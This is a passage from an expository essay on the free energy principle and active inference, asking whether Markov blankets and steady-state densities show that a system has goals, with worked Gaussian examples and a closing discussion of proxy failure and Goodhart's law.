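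Such a map exists only if blanket states that correspond to different external states also correspond to different internal states. If the clerk wrote down only "above freezing" or "below freezing", readings of 5°C and 25°C would lead to the same entry, and no map could recover the difference in the weather. For Gaussian systems, *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* shows that a map exists with probability 1 if the links between blanket and internal variables are random and there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables.

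*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) tests a blanket condition on simulated chemical spots that grow and divide. It lists three requirements for the inferential reading: a steady-state density, a blanket in that density, and a smooth synchronisation map. In its simulation, the density is a function of about two million variables, so checking even the first requirement is a large task.

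If all of this holds, the theorist can assign a belief to each internal state. In the Gaussian case, the belief $q_\mu(\eta)$ is a normal distribution centred on $\sigma(\mu)$. It has the same spread as the exact posterior $p^*(\eta\mid b)$, the distribution over external states that Bayes's rule gives once the blanket state is known. Friston and colleagues say that they define this belief by stipulation, so it was not discovered by looking inside the system.

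The variational free energy of a blanket state and an internal state is

$$F(b,\mu)=\underbrace{-\ln p^*(b,\mu)}_{\text{surprisal}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p^*(\eta\mid b)\big)}_{\text{error of the belief}}.$$

The surprisal measures how unusual it is to find the system, including its boundary, in this condition. The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\int q\ln(q/p)$, which measures how badly $q$ approximates $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so $F$ is never below the surprisal. A system can lower $F$ by improving its belief or by getting into a more usual condition.

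The same quantity also splits into *complexity* minus *accuracy*. Complexity is how far the belief diverges from what one would believe about the outside before seeing any evidence. Accuracy is how well the belief predicts the system's own states. A belief in an exotic explanation may be accurate, but its high complexity adds to the total.

### A system with three variables

A small example makes the construction less mysterious. Take one external variable, one blanket variable and one internal variable, with a Gaussian steady state of mean zero and precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix)

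$$\Pi=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a Gaussian, a zero in the precision matrix means that two variables are independent given the rest. The zeros in the corners are therefore the blanket condition. Written out, the density is

$$p^*(\eta,b,\mu)\propto\exp\!\big(-\eta^2+\eta b-b^2+b\mu-\mu^2\big).$$

For fixed $b$, completing the square in $\eta$ shows that $\eta$ is normally distributed with mean $b/2$ and variance $1/2$. The same step for $\mu$ gives the same answer, so $\boldsymbol\eta(b)=\boldsymbol\mu(b)=b/2$ and the synchronisation map is $\sigma(\mu)=\mu$. We can read the internal variable as an estimate of the external one.

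Inverting the matrix shows that $\eta$ and $\mu$ have a correlation of 1/3, which disappears once we know $b$. If we flip the sign of the link between $b$ and $\mu$, the average internal state becomes $-b/2$. We can still read it as an estimate because the map becomes $\sigma(\mu)=-\mu$, so the estimate we read from an internal state depends on the map.

The two parts of the free energy are now easy to calculate. Two normal distributions with variance $1/2$ and centres $\mu$ and $b/2$ have a divergence of $(\mu-b/2)^2$. The surprisal of $(b,\mu)$ is $(\mu-b/2)^2+b^2/2$ plus a constant. Together,

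$$F(b,\mu)=2\left(\mu-\tfrac b2\right)^2+\tfrac{b^2}{2}+\text{constant}.$$

Suppose a disturbance puts the blanket at $b=2$ and leaves the internal variable $\mu$ at 3. Ignoring the constant, the free energy is $8+2=10$. If $\mu$ moves to 1, the belief becomes exact and the free energy falls to 2. This drop is called perception in the theory. The remaining 2 depends only on the blanket, so only a change to the blanket, called action, can lower it.

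So far this is all about probabilities, and the dynamics still have to come in. With noise of strength 1 in each variable and no circulating flow, the internal variable drifts at the rate

$$\dot\mu=b-2\mu=-2\left(\mu-\tfrac b2\right),$$

straight toward the best estimate, at a speed proportional to the gap. This is steepest descent on the surprisal of $(b,\mu)$, and it is also descent on $F$, whose slope in this direction is exactly twice as steep. The blanket variable drifts at the rate $\eta-2b+\mu$. Replace $\eta$ by its average given $b$, which is $b/2$, and the rate becomes $\mu-\tfrac32b$, again straight down the slope of the surprisal. On average, therefore, the boundary also moves toward more usual states, although it has no access to the outside beyond the push it receives.

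"On average" matters here because the result about inference concerns the average internal state for a given blanket state. At any moment, the internal and external variables are each scattered around $b/2$ with variance $1/2$. If we used the current value of $\mu$ to estimate $\eta$, our mean squared error would be 1, which is worse than the 0.75 we would get by guessing zero every time. Using the average internal state, $b/2$, would reduce the error to 0.5.

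Free energy does not always fall steadily, either. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* simulates systems recovering from a very unusual blanket state and finds that their average free energy mostly falls. This average can rise for a while if circulating flow is strong compared with the downhill flow.

The matrix $\Pi$ is symmetric, so we can equally describe the external variable as estimating the internal one. Friston and colleagues accept that the labels "internal" and "external" can in general be swapped, and treat the two sides as tracking each other. In the cellar example, if the notebook holds beliefs about the weather, then the weather also holds beliefs about the notebook.

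Friston and colleagues also ask whether the talk of inference in their own derivation is just "teleological window-dressing". They define the belief as the exact posterior, so the divergence is zero by construction and contributes nothing to the slope that the system follows. In statisticians' variational inference, by contrast, the data stay fixed and the divergence supplies the entire slope. Friston and colleagues answer that the system's most likely path is also the path taken by a Bayesian filter, a procedure that engineers use to track a moving quantity from noisy readings. They think this makes the system's inference more than "as if". This match gives a second, more familiar algorithm with the same behaviour, but an observer of the system would still see only the behaviour.

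### Preference as frequency

Goals enter the free energy principle through surprisal, the negative log-probability of a state. Friston and colleagues pair a state's log-probability with its *value* in reinforcement learning. High-probability states are characteristic of the system, so the system acts as though it valued them. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* likewise interprets the steady state a system maintains as its "preferences or goal".

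For instance, suppose a person's temperature over a year is normally distributed around 37°C with a standard deviation of 0.4. A temperature of 39°C is five standard deviations above the mean, so its surprisal is $5^2/2=12.5$ higher than that of 37°C. An observer who treats higher surprisal as lower preference concludes from the temperature readings alone that this body prefers 37°C and strongly dislikes 39°C.

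In the three-variable example, the cost of a blanket and internal state is $\tfrac34b^2-b\mu+\mu^2$, which is the cost function of a controller with a target of zero for both variables. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* develops this comparison by treating the mean of the steady state as the set point and the precision matrix as the weights on the errors. In one of its simulations, a rise in the active variable leads to a sharp fall in the sensory variable, much as a controller corrects a disturbance after a short delay. But both the target and the weights come from the steady-state density, so they depend partly on the noise, as with the tightrope walker.

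Friston's later work fairly readily accepts that the principle assumes little. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised June 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston say the mathematics formalises a truism, that on average systems do what they do on average. They say we can model any separable thing *as if* it inferred the causes of what disturbs it and acted to remain the kind of thing it is. For example, a fish out of water is in a surprising state for a fish, and it will soon stop being a fish if it stays there. They also suggest that "estimator" might be a better word than "belief", since any two coupled systems hold models of each other in what they call a very trivial sense. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that a thing must maintain its Markov blanket to persist and that doing so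 is equivalent to inference.

Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, themselves call the description "somewhat tautological". Their account of preference also covers more than a single favourite state. Rewards mark regions that an agent keeps returning to, and punishments mark regions where it is never found. A system may pass close to a series of unstable resting points, leaving each one for the next, and so look as if it seeks out each in turn. This suits the hungry rat much better than a single resting point does. It also moves the apparent goal-seeking into the circulating part of the flow, because a system going round such a cycle need not be descending anything. The paper notes that for some open systems, including certain chemical reactions that spread through space, nobody has established a comparable description.

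### Agents with a goal written in

After its remark about tautology, *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* suggests getting useful behaviour out of the theory by specifying the preferred states in advance, as part of the agent's model of the world. These preferred states give an active inference agent its goal.

Levine sets out such an agent in discrete time. At each step the world is in a hidden state $z_t$, and the agent receives an observation $x_t$ and chooses an action. It has a model of how states produce observations and how actions change states. It updates its belief about $z_t$ by choosing the distribution with the lowest variational free energy, $F$, from some manageable family. This is easier to compute than exact Bayesian updating because calculating $F$ doesn't require a sum over every possible state of the world.

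The modeller then adds a *goal distribution* $g$, which gives each observation a probability according to how much the agent should like receiving it. Let $Q_\pi$ be the distribution over futures that the agent predicts if it follows the policy $\pi$. The agent looks for a policy with a low expected free energy,

$$G(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb E_{Q_\pi}\!\left[-\ln g(x_t)\right]-\sum_t \mathrm{MI}_\pi(z_t;x_t).$$

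The first sum is the surprise the agent expects, measured against the goal. The second contains the *mutual information* between hidden state and observation, which is how much the agent expects to learn about the world from each observation. The second sum is subtracted, so the agent seeks information for its own sake.

Levine points out that if $g$ puts nearly all its mass on a body temperature of 37°C, the agent will find cold surprising and put on a coat. This sounds just like the person with the thermometer, but here the 37 comes from the agent's program. Suppose the agent has only a thin coat and spends the whole winter at 34°C. An observer who reads preferences off the steady state will conclude that it prefers 34°C. But its program still specifies 37°C, and it would put on a thicker coat if somebody offered one.

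To see the effect of the information term, suppose a rat knows that there is grain in one of two boxes, with equal odds. For one step it can either sniff, and smell which box holds the grain, or sit still and notice nothing. Let $g$ give a probability of 0.05 to noticing nothing and to each of the two smells. The expected surprise is then $-\ln 0.05\approx3.00$ for either action. Sniffing also resolves a fifty-fifty question, so the information term subtracts $\ln2\approx0.69$ from its score. The rat sniffs because sniffing has the lower score, 2.30 against 3.00 for sitting still. It would sit still only if $g$ made noticing nothing more than twice as probable as each smell.

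A conventional utility maximiser would also sniff, but only if it planned far enough ahead to see that the smell leads to the right box. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for that planning that takes less computation. In some versions, the information term is the agent's only reason to sniff. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) notes that the standard score applies to fixed sequences of actions, which cannot include "if the smell is on the left, go left". A fixed plan to sniff and then go left finds the grain half the time, as often as going left without sniffing.

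*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) uses a common rule for choosing between policies, which gives each one a probability proportional to $e^{-G}$. With the scores above, the rat sniffs two times out of three.

How does this relate to ordinary utility? Set

$$u(\tau)=\sum_t\ln g(x_t),$$

where $\tau$ is a whole history. Then minimising the first sum in $G$ is the same as maximising expected utility. Levine adds that nothing is lost by writing preferences as probabilities, because any bounded utility over observations equals $\ln g$ for some $g$, up to an added constant. For example, a utility of 1 for warm and 0 for cold becomes $g(\text{warm})=0.73$ and $g(\text{cold})=0.27$. What the formula can't express is a utility that fails to add up over time, such as wanting to eat exactly once, or one that concerns the world rather than what the agent observes of it. *Sophisticated Policies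 from Epistemic Priors* deals with the latter by putting the preferences on hidden states.

The translation covers only the first sum, though, and the second changes what the goal means. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the observation minus whatever uncertainty would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Substituting this into $G$ gives, for each step,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(Q_\pi(x_t)\,\|\,g(x_t)\big)+\text{(remaining uncertainty about } x_t \text{ given } z_t).$$

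The full score is lowest when the agent's predicted observations match $g$. Compare a room that is always warm with one that is warm on a random 73% of days, and suppose the agent can always tell whether it is warm. A utility maximiser would choose the first room. The active inference agent gives the first room a score of 0.31 and the second a score of zero, so it chooses the second. Doubling the utilities would not change the utility maximiser's choice, but it would raise $g(\text{warm})$ to 0.88, and the active inference agent would then prefer a room that is warm on 88% of days. A modeller who wants a warm room therefore has to give warmth a probability very close to 1.

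Modellers can also leave the goal out. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) gives every observation the same preference, which makes the goal term constant. Only the term that favours learning how the world works then affects the agent's behaviour, so it explores without preferring any particular outcome.

*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* comes closest to connecting the description of persistent systems to the design of agents. Its agent learns a small arcade game from scratch by building a model from its observations. It keeps the transitions that lead from rewarded states back to rewarded states, discards those that lead to punished states, and works backwards from the goal to find the shortest route. The resulting model has an attracting set that passes through the goals, so an observer watching the trained agent could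 infer many of its preferences from the states it revisits. But those states attract the agent because they came with a reward, and the agent did not choose what the game rewards.

### The dark room

The best-known objection to the idea that minimising surprise could explain behaviour is the *dark-room problem*. It asks why living things that minimise surprise don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected happens in one.

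In Levine's terms, the dark room problem arises when the agent's own prediction $Q_\pi$ replaces $g$. The expected surprise is then $\mathbb E[-\ln Q_\pi(x_t)]$, which measures only how unpredictable the future is. An agent can bring it close to zero by going wherever it can predict everything. The standard answer has two parts. First, surprise in the first sum of $G$ is relative to the goal distribution, so a creature whose $g$ is concentrated on being fed will find the dark room more and more surprising as it gets hungry, however well it predicted the hunger. Second, a room with nothing to observe offers no information, so the second sum favours leaving to explore.

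The goal distribution $g$ does more than the search for information to keep the agent out of a dark room. An agent that has learned everything about its surroundings, and can foresee every change in them, gains nothing by looking again, so without another preference it has no reason to leave the dark. A preference for food still gives it a reason, but only because the modeller put food into $g$. If $g$ were concentrated on darkness and silence, the same agent would head for the dark room.

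An observer who infers preferences from a steady state would say that a swallow avoids dark rooms, because it spends very little of its life in them and they are therefore high-surprisal states for it. For a mole, darkness is a low-surprisal state. Neither case is a counterexample, but the observer had to know where the animal lives before saying what it prefers.

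## Does the free energy description show that a system has goals?

Some critics of the free energy principle say that its mathematics fails, or holds for very few systems. Others say that even if the mathematics held for every system, it would not show that any of them has goals.

### Gaps in the derivation

Friston's 2013 article *Life as we know it* concludes that a system's internal states will appear to have solved a problem of Bayesian inference. Biehl and colleagues checked the argument step by step and found that several steps do not follow.

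One gap concerns the blanket itself. The 2013 article defines it by influence: the inside and the outside affect each other only by way of the blanket. Later papers define it by statistical independence given the blanket. You might expect the first condition to guarantee the second, but it doesn't. Take

$$\dot\eta=-\eta+b,\qquad \dot b=-b,\qquad \dot\mu=-\mu+b,$$

with independent noise of strength 1 in each variable. The external variable $\eta$ and the internal variable $\mu$ never touch. Yet if we collect all the moments at which $b$ has some particular value, $\eta$ and $\mu$ have a correlation of 0.2 among them. Both lag behind $b$, so if $\eta$ is high for the present value of $b$, then $b$ was probably higher a moment ago, and $\mu$ is probably high too. Biehl and colleagues give a counterexample with four variables, and another to the reverse implication.

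A larger gap concerns the central lemma of 2013, which states that there is a belief $q(\eta\mid\mu)$, fixed by the internal state alone, such that the internal and active states descend its free energy. Biehl and colleagues prove that some systems have no such belief. Where one exists, it may be far from the exact posterior. The original proof argues that the divergence between the two has zero slope, so it must be at its minimum and therefore zero. This doesn't follow, because the slope is also zero wherever the divergence is constant, even if its value is large.

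Suppose we assign the internal variable of the three-variable Gaussian system with precision matrix $\Pi$ a fixed belief that the external variable is around 100. If this belief has the same variance as the posterior, its error is $(100-b/2)^2$. The error doesn't depend on $\mu$, so it adds nothing to the slope that $\mu$ follows. The motion of $\mu$ therefore exactly descends the free energy of this belief, even though the belief is badly wrong and stays fixed.

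Later versions assign the belief to the most likely internal state for a given blanket state. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples to the lemma do not apply to this version, but they call it a different proposal. In the case of the clerk in the cellar, though, anyone who knows the thermometer's reading can work out the most likely notebook entry without opening the notebook, so it is unclear why we should assign the belief to the notebook rather than to the thermometer.

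Lancelot Da Costa, who has worked on several of the repairs, seems to agree that they were needed. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), he recalls realising as a student that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" that did not yet have rigorous foundations. The repaired theory is a set of results about averages, which hold under conditions that have to be checked. Active inference agents are unaffected, as Biehl and colleagues say, because the engineer assumes from the start that the agent minimises free energy.

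### Which systems qualify?

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) checked the conditions in about the simplest systems that could meet them. The systems' equations are linear, each variable returns to rest on its own, and the variables influence one another weakly.

When influences are weak, the blanket can be nearly exact. In the lagging example above, if $b$ influences the other two variables a tenth as strongly, their leftover correlation drops from 0.2 to about 0.0025. For stronger influences, Aguilera and colleagues find that an exact blanket generally requires perfectly symmetric couplings or effects that happen to cancel.

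The derivation also requires the circulating part of the flow to stay within each of the four groups of variables (external, sensory, active and internal). In these systems, the groups must then influence each other symmetrically. A frog's eye responds to a passing fly far more than the fly responds to the eye, and Aguilera and colleagues point out that living things depend on such asymmetries. Biehl and colleagues had found a related problem in an earlier version of the derivation, which restricted the circulating flow so tightly that the sensory variables could not act directly on the internal ones.

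Their objection about averages seems to me the most serious of the mathematical ones, so it is worth working through.

When the blanket variable of the Gaussian system is $b=2$, the best estimate of the external variable $\eta$ is $b/2=1$. The external variable's drift is $b-2\eta$, which averages zero over all the moments at which $b=2$, because $\eta$ averages 1. But the blanket variable is returning toward zero at an average rate of 2, so the best estimate is falling at a rate of 1. In a description built from the average drift, the estimate stays still. Aguilera and colleagues also give a two-variable system that spirals in toward its resting point while the average drift for a given blanket state points outward.

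Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already weakened their claim somewhat in their reply to Biehl and colleagues, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). Aguilera and colleagues quote them as saying that the inference appears "only in expectation", much as a brain's response to a stimulus shows up when an experimenter averages many trials. Aguilera and colleagues respond that a population may on average maximise some measure of fitness, but this tells us very little about what one animal will do next. That seems right about goals, because an observer usually wants to know what a particular animal is after on a particular occasion.

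The defenders also reply that the critics looked at systems that were too small. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, concede that sparse influence does not guarantee a blanket. They work out exactly when it does for Gaussian steady states, including those of some nonlinear systems, and leave realistic models to future work. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) proposes a "sparse coupling conjecture", which states that every sufficiently large and sparsely connected random system has a blanket. If it is true, blankets would be rare in systems of four variables but nearly universal in systems the size of a cell.

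Another option is to use the blanket over whole histories, which the lagging example does have. But the preferences came from the steady-state density, so an observer would now need the surprisal of whole histories. That is much harder to estimate, because a rat's history over a month, for example, never repeats exactly.

### Does it help to apply to everything?

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, deny that the free energy principle is as general as its supporters claim. The trick they describe is to extend Bayesian inference to every domain by drawing Markov blankets around things. Maxwell Ramstead replied in *One person's modus ponens* (2022) that their argument is valid but has a false premise, since later work gives reason to expect Markov blankets in large systems.

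If Ramstead is right, a blanket is poor evidence that a system has goals. Suppose every system with goals has a blanket, and so do 95% of the systems without goals. Finding a blanket then raises the odds that a system has goals by a factor of about 1.05. This is a problem for defenders of the free energy principle, because the principle may not cover animals if few systems meet the conditions, and it covers thunderstorms as well as animals if nearly all do.

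Defenders of the free energy principle can answer that many principles in physics apply to everything. Millidge and colleagues note that recent papers connect the free energy principle with the principle of least action, and physicists don't consider it a flaw that least action applies to stones. This is a good defence of the free energy principle as physics. But nobody can use least action to predict how a particular pendulum will move without first writing down its Lagrangian. Similarly, Millidge and colleagues explain that the free energy principle yields concrete algorithms only once a theorist has specified a model of the world, a family of beliefs and a procedure for inference. Any conclusion the theory supports about one animal's goals therefore has to come from those additions.

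### A boundary in the world or in the model

Even a perfect Markov blanket might be only a statistical convenience, as Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They distinguish *Pearl blankets*, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from *Friston blankets*. A statistician uses a Pearl blanket to identify which variables she can ignore once she knows certain others. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary, such as the one between a cell and its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues object that people establish a Pearl blanket and then draw conclusions that only a Friston blanket could support, about where organisms and minds end.

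Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, denies that there are two kinds of blanket. In his view, a blanket is one mathematical object that behaves differently in a static network and in a system that changes over time. Similarly, the number 1 is the same number among the whole numbers, where no number lies between it and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many do. More importantly, he takes an instrumentalist view of the whole theory, treating scientific models as useful fictions. On this reading, a scientist can model the organism *as if* it were modelling its world, without claiming that it really does.

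If the boundary, the beliefs and the preferences all belong to the scientist's model, the theory avoids the charge of bad metaphysics, but we learn much less from it about goals than we might have hoped. It becomes another way to treat a system as if it were an agent, which Dennett's intentional stance already provided. To be worth adopting, the free energy description would have to predict better than Dennett's stance, and the existence of a Markov blanket does not show that it does.

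Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, think Bruineberg and colleagues draw the line too sharply. A scientist can start with a blanket as a tool, add details of how a cell builds and repairs its membrane, and end up with fairly specific claims about a real boundary. They make a similar point about the difference between *being* a model and *having* one. The Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, has two weighted arms that swing outward and close the valve as the engine speeds up. An outsider can read the engine's speed off the angle of the arms, so the governor is in some sense a model of the engine, but it doesn't consult one. Seth and colleagues say we are justified in crediting a system with *having* a model if this leads to testable predictions we would not otherwise have made. A blanket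 and a steady state don't meet that standard by themselves.

### Preferences that leave no room for failure

Even if all the mathematics is right and the boundaries are real, taking a system's preferences from its steady state is a problem, because the system could then never persistently fail to satisfy those preferences.

Let $g$ be the distribution of states that a system prefers, and $p^*$ the distribution of states it is actually in over the long run. Its average cost is

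$$\mathbb E_{p^*}[-\ln g(x)] = H(p^*)+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,g),$$

where $H(p^*)$ is the entropy, or how unpredictable the system's states are. The divergence measures how far the system's life is from the life it prefers. The steady-state reading sets $g=p^*$, which makes the divergence zero for every system there is. A swallow can have a bad afternoon, because an improbable state still has a high surprisal. It can't have a bad life. In both of the formalisms that Levine compares, by contrast, the goal is a separate ingredient (a utility function or a goal distribution), so an agent can fall short of it for as long as it exists.

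A smoker might have tried to give up eleven times and still smoke on 90% of days. The steady-state reading gives him a preference of 0.9 for smoking days, which he satisfies perfectly. If his own preference is instead 0.05 for smoking days and 0.95 for the rest, the divergence of his behaviour from his preference is about 2.4, which seems a better description of his situation. A defender could widen the description to include the nicotine patches, the promises to his wife and the guilt, but this would only add them to the things characteristic of him. On this wider reading, he would prefer the whole cycle of quitting and relapsing, and the relapses would count as successes as much as the attempts to stop.

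Dying organisms pose a different problem. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* describes how a system that drifts toward improbable states tends to get pushed back, and so keeps its recognisable form. In the last days of a fatal infection, this stops happening. The patient has no steady state, so we can't use the theory to assign her preferences just when we most want to say that her body is failing. We can use the probability density of her states during her healthy years, which gives a sensible answer, but that answer depends on the period we choose, and over a long enough period the most characteristic state of any organism is being dead.

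If the density describes the species instead of the individual, an individual can fail. But most sea turtle hatchlings die young, and nobody would conclude that they are trying to.

A stone keeps its shape for a million years, rarely enters an unusual state and, like everything else, matches its steady-state preferences exactly. Defenders who regard the free energy principle as a truism can accept this, since they do not claim that the stone wants anything. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for growing AI systems out of many competing units, calls the principle a physical law rather than a goal or a reward. In its design, units that process data efficiently gain energy, and units that run out of energy dissolve. The units that remain are those that happen to minimise free energy, although nobody instructs them to.

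This is a clear account of selection, and it allows a unit to fail by dissolving. But every unit is judged by the same standard, survival, so the standard can't distinguish what one surviving unit pursues from what another does. It also fits poorly with the idea that minimising free energy is a law. If minimising free energy follows from being a bounded thing that lasts, units that dissolve don't break the law, because it no longer applies to them.

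### Models that reach into the future

Some proponents have responded by reserving goals, in the full sense, for systems with *temporal depth*. A system has temporal depth if its model includes the later effects of different actions it might take. A cup of tea cools toward the temperature of the room, and we can describe it as minimising free energy from moment to moment. The person about to drink it adds cold milk because she expects to burn her tongue otherwise. She scores possible futures by their expected free energy, and her goal is a state that may never come about, for instance because she pours too much milk. On this proposal, people and many animals can have goals, but the weather and natural selection can't.

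This is an improvement, because plans can go wrong. It also draws the line between systems with and without goals roughly where most people would. But an observer sees only what the system does, and plenty of shallow systems look as though they plan. A heating timer that comes on at five in the morning seems to anticipate that the household will get up at six, but it still comes on at five when the family is away on holiday.

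The holiday suggests a general test. The observer changes what an action will lead to, lets the system find out about the change without suffering the consequence, and checks whether its behaviour changes straight away. Suppose the rat in the barn has reached the grain by the left-hand passage every night for a month. One evening it sees from a beam overhead that a sack is blocking the far end of that passage. If it then takes the right-hand passage without first trying the left, a rule of repeating whatever worked before cannot explain its choice. The observer can move the sack two or three turns further along to estimate how far ahead the rat's model reaches. A long enough list of rules could still imitate any one of these results, but it would need a new entry for each new obstacle, whereas the hypothesis that the rat has a map predicts the result in advance, as Seth and colleagues require.

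Reaching a goal is, on its own, much weaker evidence. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compares artificial agents that have soft or hard preferences, with and without intermediate goals. Some of the agents never came to rate any of the action sequences that solve the task as more probable than the rest, but they usually carried out one of the correct sequences and reached the goal anyway. The experimenters could identify these agents because they could read the agents' internal probabilities. An outside observer would probably have credited all the agents with a successful plan.

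Temporal depth also leaves part of the earlier problem unsolved. The formal version of the proposal still penalizes a future according to the surprisal of the sensations along it, judged by the trajectories characteristic of the system. Suppose the smoker remembers on Friday that the shop closes early on Sunday, and buys two packs to last the weekend. With temporal depth, the theory lets us describe this as a plan that worked. It still doesn't let us say that he wanted to stop, unless an observer with other evidence of that wish writes it into the model.

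## How can a goal differ from the quantity a system optimises?

To say that the smoker wants to stop, an observer needs one quantity for what the smoker does and another for what he wants. Economists have long distinguished a goal from a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people (or natural selection) optimise in its place, and biologists and AI researchers now do too. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the goal once somebody optimises it.

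### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. Deliveries grew exponentially, but the rats underground seemed as numerous as ever. Because the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials began paying one cent per tail instead, and opened the scheme to the general public. People then noticed rats without tails, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents started rat farms. When the officials ended the bounty, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the city's rat population surged.

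John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, use this story to introduce a scheme with four parts. A *regulator* (the colonial government) has a *goal* (fewer rats). It rewards or selects *agents* (the residents) according to a *proxy* (the number of tails). An agent here is anything that the regulator's feedback acts on, including embryos and patterns of brain activity. It need not plan, but it must have several ways to produce the proxy.

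The officials used a proxy because they could not continuously count the rats, and a count would not have shown them which residents to pay. They also could not foresee everything people might do to earn a cent. Anyone who wants to choose consistently between options has to rank them on a single scale, and for most goals no such scale exists until someone invents it.

According to John and colleagues, a pressure toward what they call *proxy failure* arises when feedback has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some actions affect the proxy and the goal differently. Killing a wild rat earns a cent and removes a rat. Sealing a grain store would also reduce the number of rats, but it earns nothing. Breeding rats earns many cents and makes the problem worse. Once tails are worth money, effort shifts toward the cheapest way to produce them, which is often useless for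 the goal. They think more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure, though they say nobody has rigorously tested the idea.

The same thing can happen without anybody scheming. A primate mother's body ends some pregnancies early and continues others, and it originally used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, chorionic gonadotropin. An embryo that made more of this hormone was more likely to survive, whatever its health, so genes for higher production spread. Mothers that responded only to higher levels then had an advantage, and embryos evolved to produce still more. Mutations also made the hormone last longer in the blood. Today's embryos make what one physiologist called "heroic" amounts. The mother's line is the regulator, healthy offspring are the goal, and the hormone is the proxy. John and colleagues call this kind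 of arms race a *proxy treadmill*.

An observer could say that Hanoi's residents maximised a single quantity, their income from tails net of effort. This description even explains the farms, but it includes no goal that the bounty failed to achieve. We met the same difficulty when taking preferences from a steady state, and it also arises in economics. John and colleagues cite Becker and Murphy's 1988 argument that drug-taking must reflect an addict's preferences because the addict takes drugs, and they point out that this rules out failure by assumption. To say that the bounty went wrong, we need a second quantity that can go down while the first goes up.

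### Where does the second quantity come from?

In Hanoi the goal came from people who could say what they were trying to do, but a declared goal may not be the real one. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, treats the goal of an institution such as science or a market as an agreement about what it should achieve, but allows that the supposed goal may be only a public justification. He also observes that nobody can state Goodhart's law without first positing a goal. We therefore can't use the law to discover the goal. A hospital that treats more patients every year without making them healthier is a case of proxy failure if it exists for their health, but a success if it exists to make money.

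When a mother's body screens embryos, the goal of the screening comes from a history of selection, and the mother doesn't have to represent it. Mothers whose bodies invested in unhealthy embryos left fewer descendants, which is why we say the screening is *for* healthy offspring.

The second quantity can also come from a larger system. A company whose goal is profit may judge its sales department by revenue, and the department may judge its staff by the number of calls they make. The staff then keep their calls short, even when a longer call would have led to a sale. Revenue is the company's proxy and the department's goal. John and colleagues argue that selection at higher levels limits how far a proxy can drift from the goal, because a firm whose proxies are bad enough goes bankrupt. But the hierarchy ends at the market or at natural selection, where there is only one quantity because there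 is no further goal for the system to fall short of.

None of these sources is found in the behaviour of the regulated agents. Jonas's objection about the torpedo is similar, since the goal there belongs to the navy. The scheme is much less informative about any goals the torpedo, or the rat farmer, might have of their own.

Addiction is the hardest case to fit, because the regulator and the agents are parts of one person. John and colleagues treat bursts of dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for value. The agents are neural representations of things to do. They compete for attention and time, and the brain strengthens the ones followed by a burst of dopamine. A drug produces the burst directly, so the brain comes to overvalue drug-taking, and everything else seems less worth doing.

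One commentator on the article asked whose desires count when we call this a failure. Considered on its own, the dopamine system is working as it should. If the addict is happy to be one, there might be no failure for the whole person either. On this view, two adaptive systems are adjusting to each other, and we can say which is supposed to control which only by looking at them from within some larger system.

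John and colleagues agree with much of this. They say that a claim of failure is specific to one regulator's goal, and their discussion of artificial sweeteners shows how the judgment can change with the goal. Aspartame binds to the receptor for sweetness and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. The receptor evolved to help find energy-rich food, so sweetness with almost no energy is a failure by that standard, but it is what someone on a diet wants.

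In an appendix, they defend imputing goals anyway on the grounds that it is useful and concise. They appeal to teleonomy and to Dennett's intentional stance, and say that we may treat a peahen as if she were trying to have fit offspring even if she represents no such aim. They also argue that reinforcement and natural selection work alike, since in both cases the consequences of an action or trait determine whether it becomes more common. If so, the same vocabulary can describe both, whatever goals turn out to be.

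This seems a reasonable defence, but a goal should count as "useful" only if attributing it lets us predict something that we couldn't predict from the proxy alone. It often does. An official who wanted fewer rats would stop paying for tails once he heard about the rat farms, whereas one who wanted tails for their own sake would welcome the farms. The officials did stop paying, although a shortage of money could have had the same effect. The mothers' rising threshold is similar evidence in the embryo's case. John and colleagues write that "the only tangible footprints that goals leave behind in the physical world are proxies". That is a little too pessimistic, because regulators also leave a record of when they changed their proxies and for what purpose.

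### Four mechanisms

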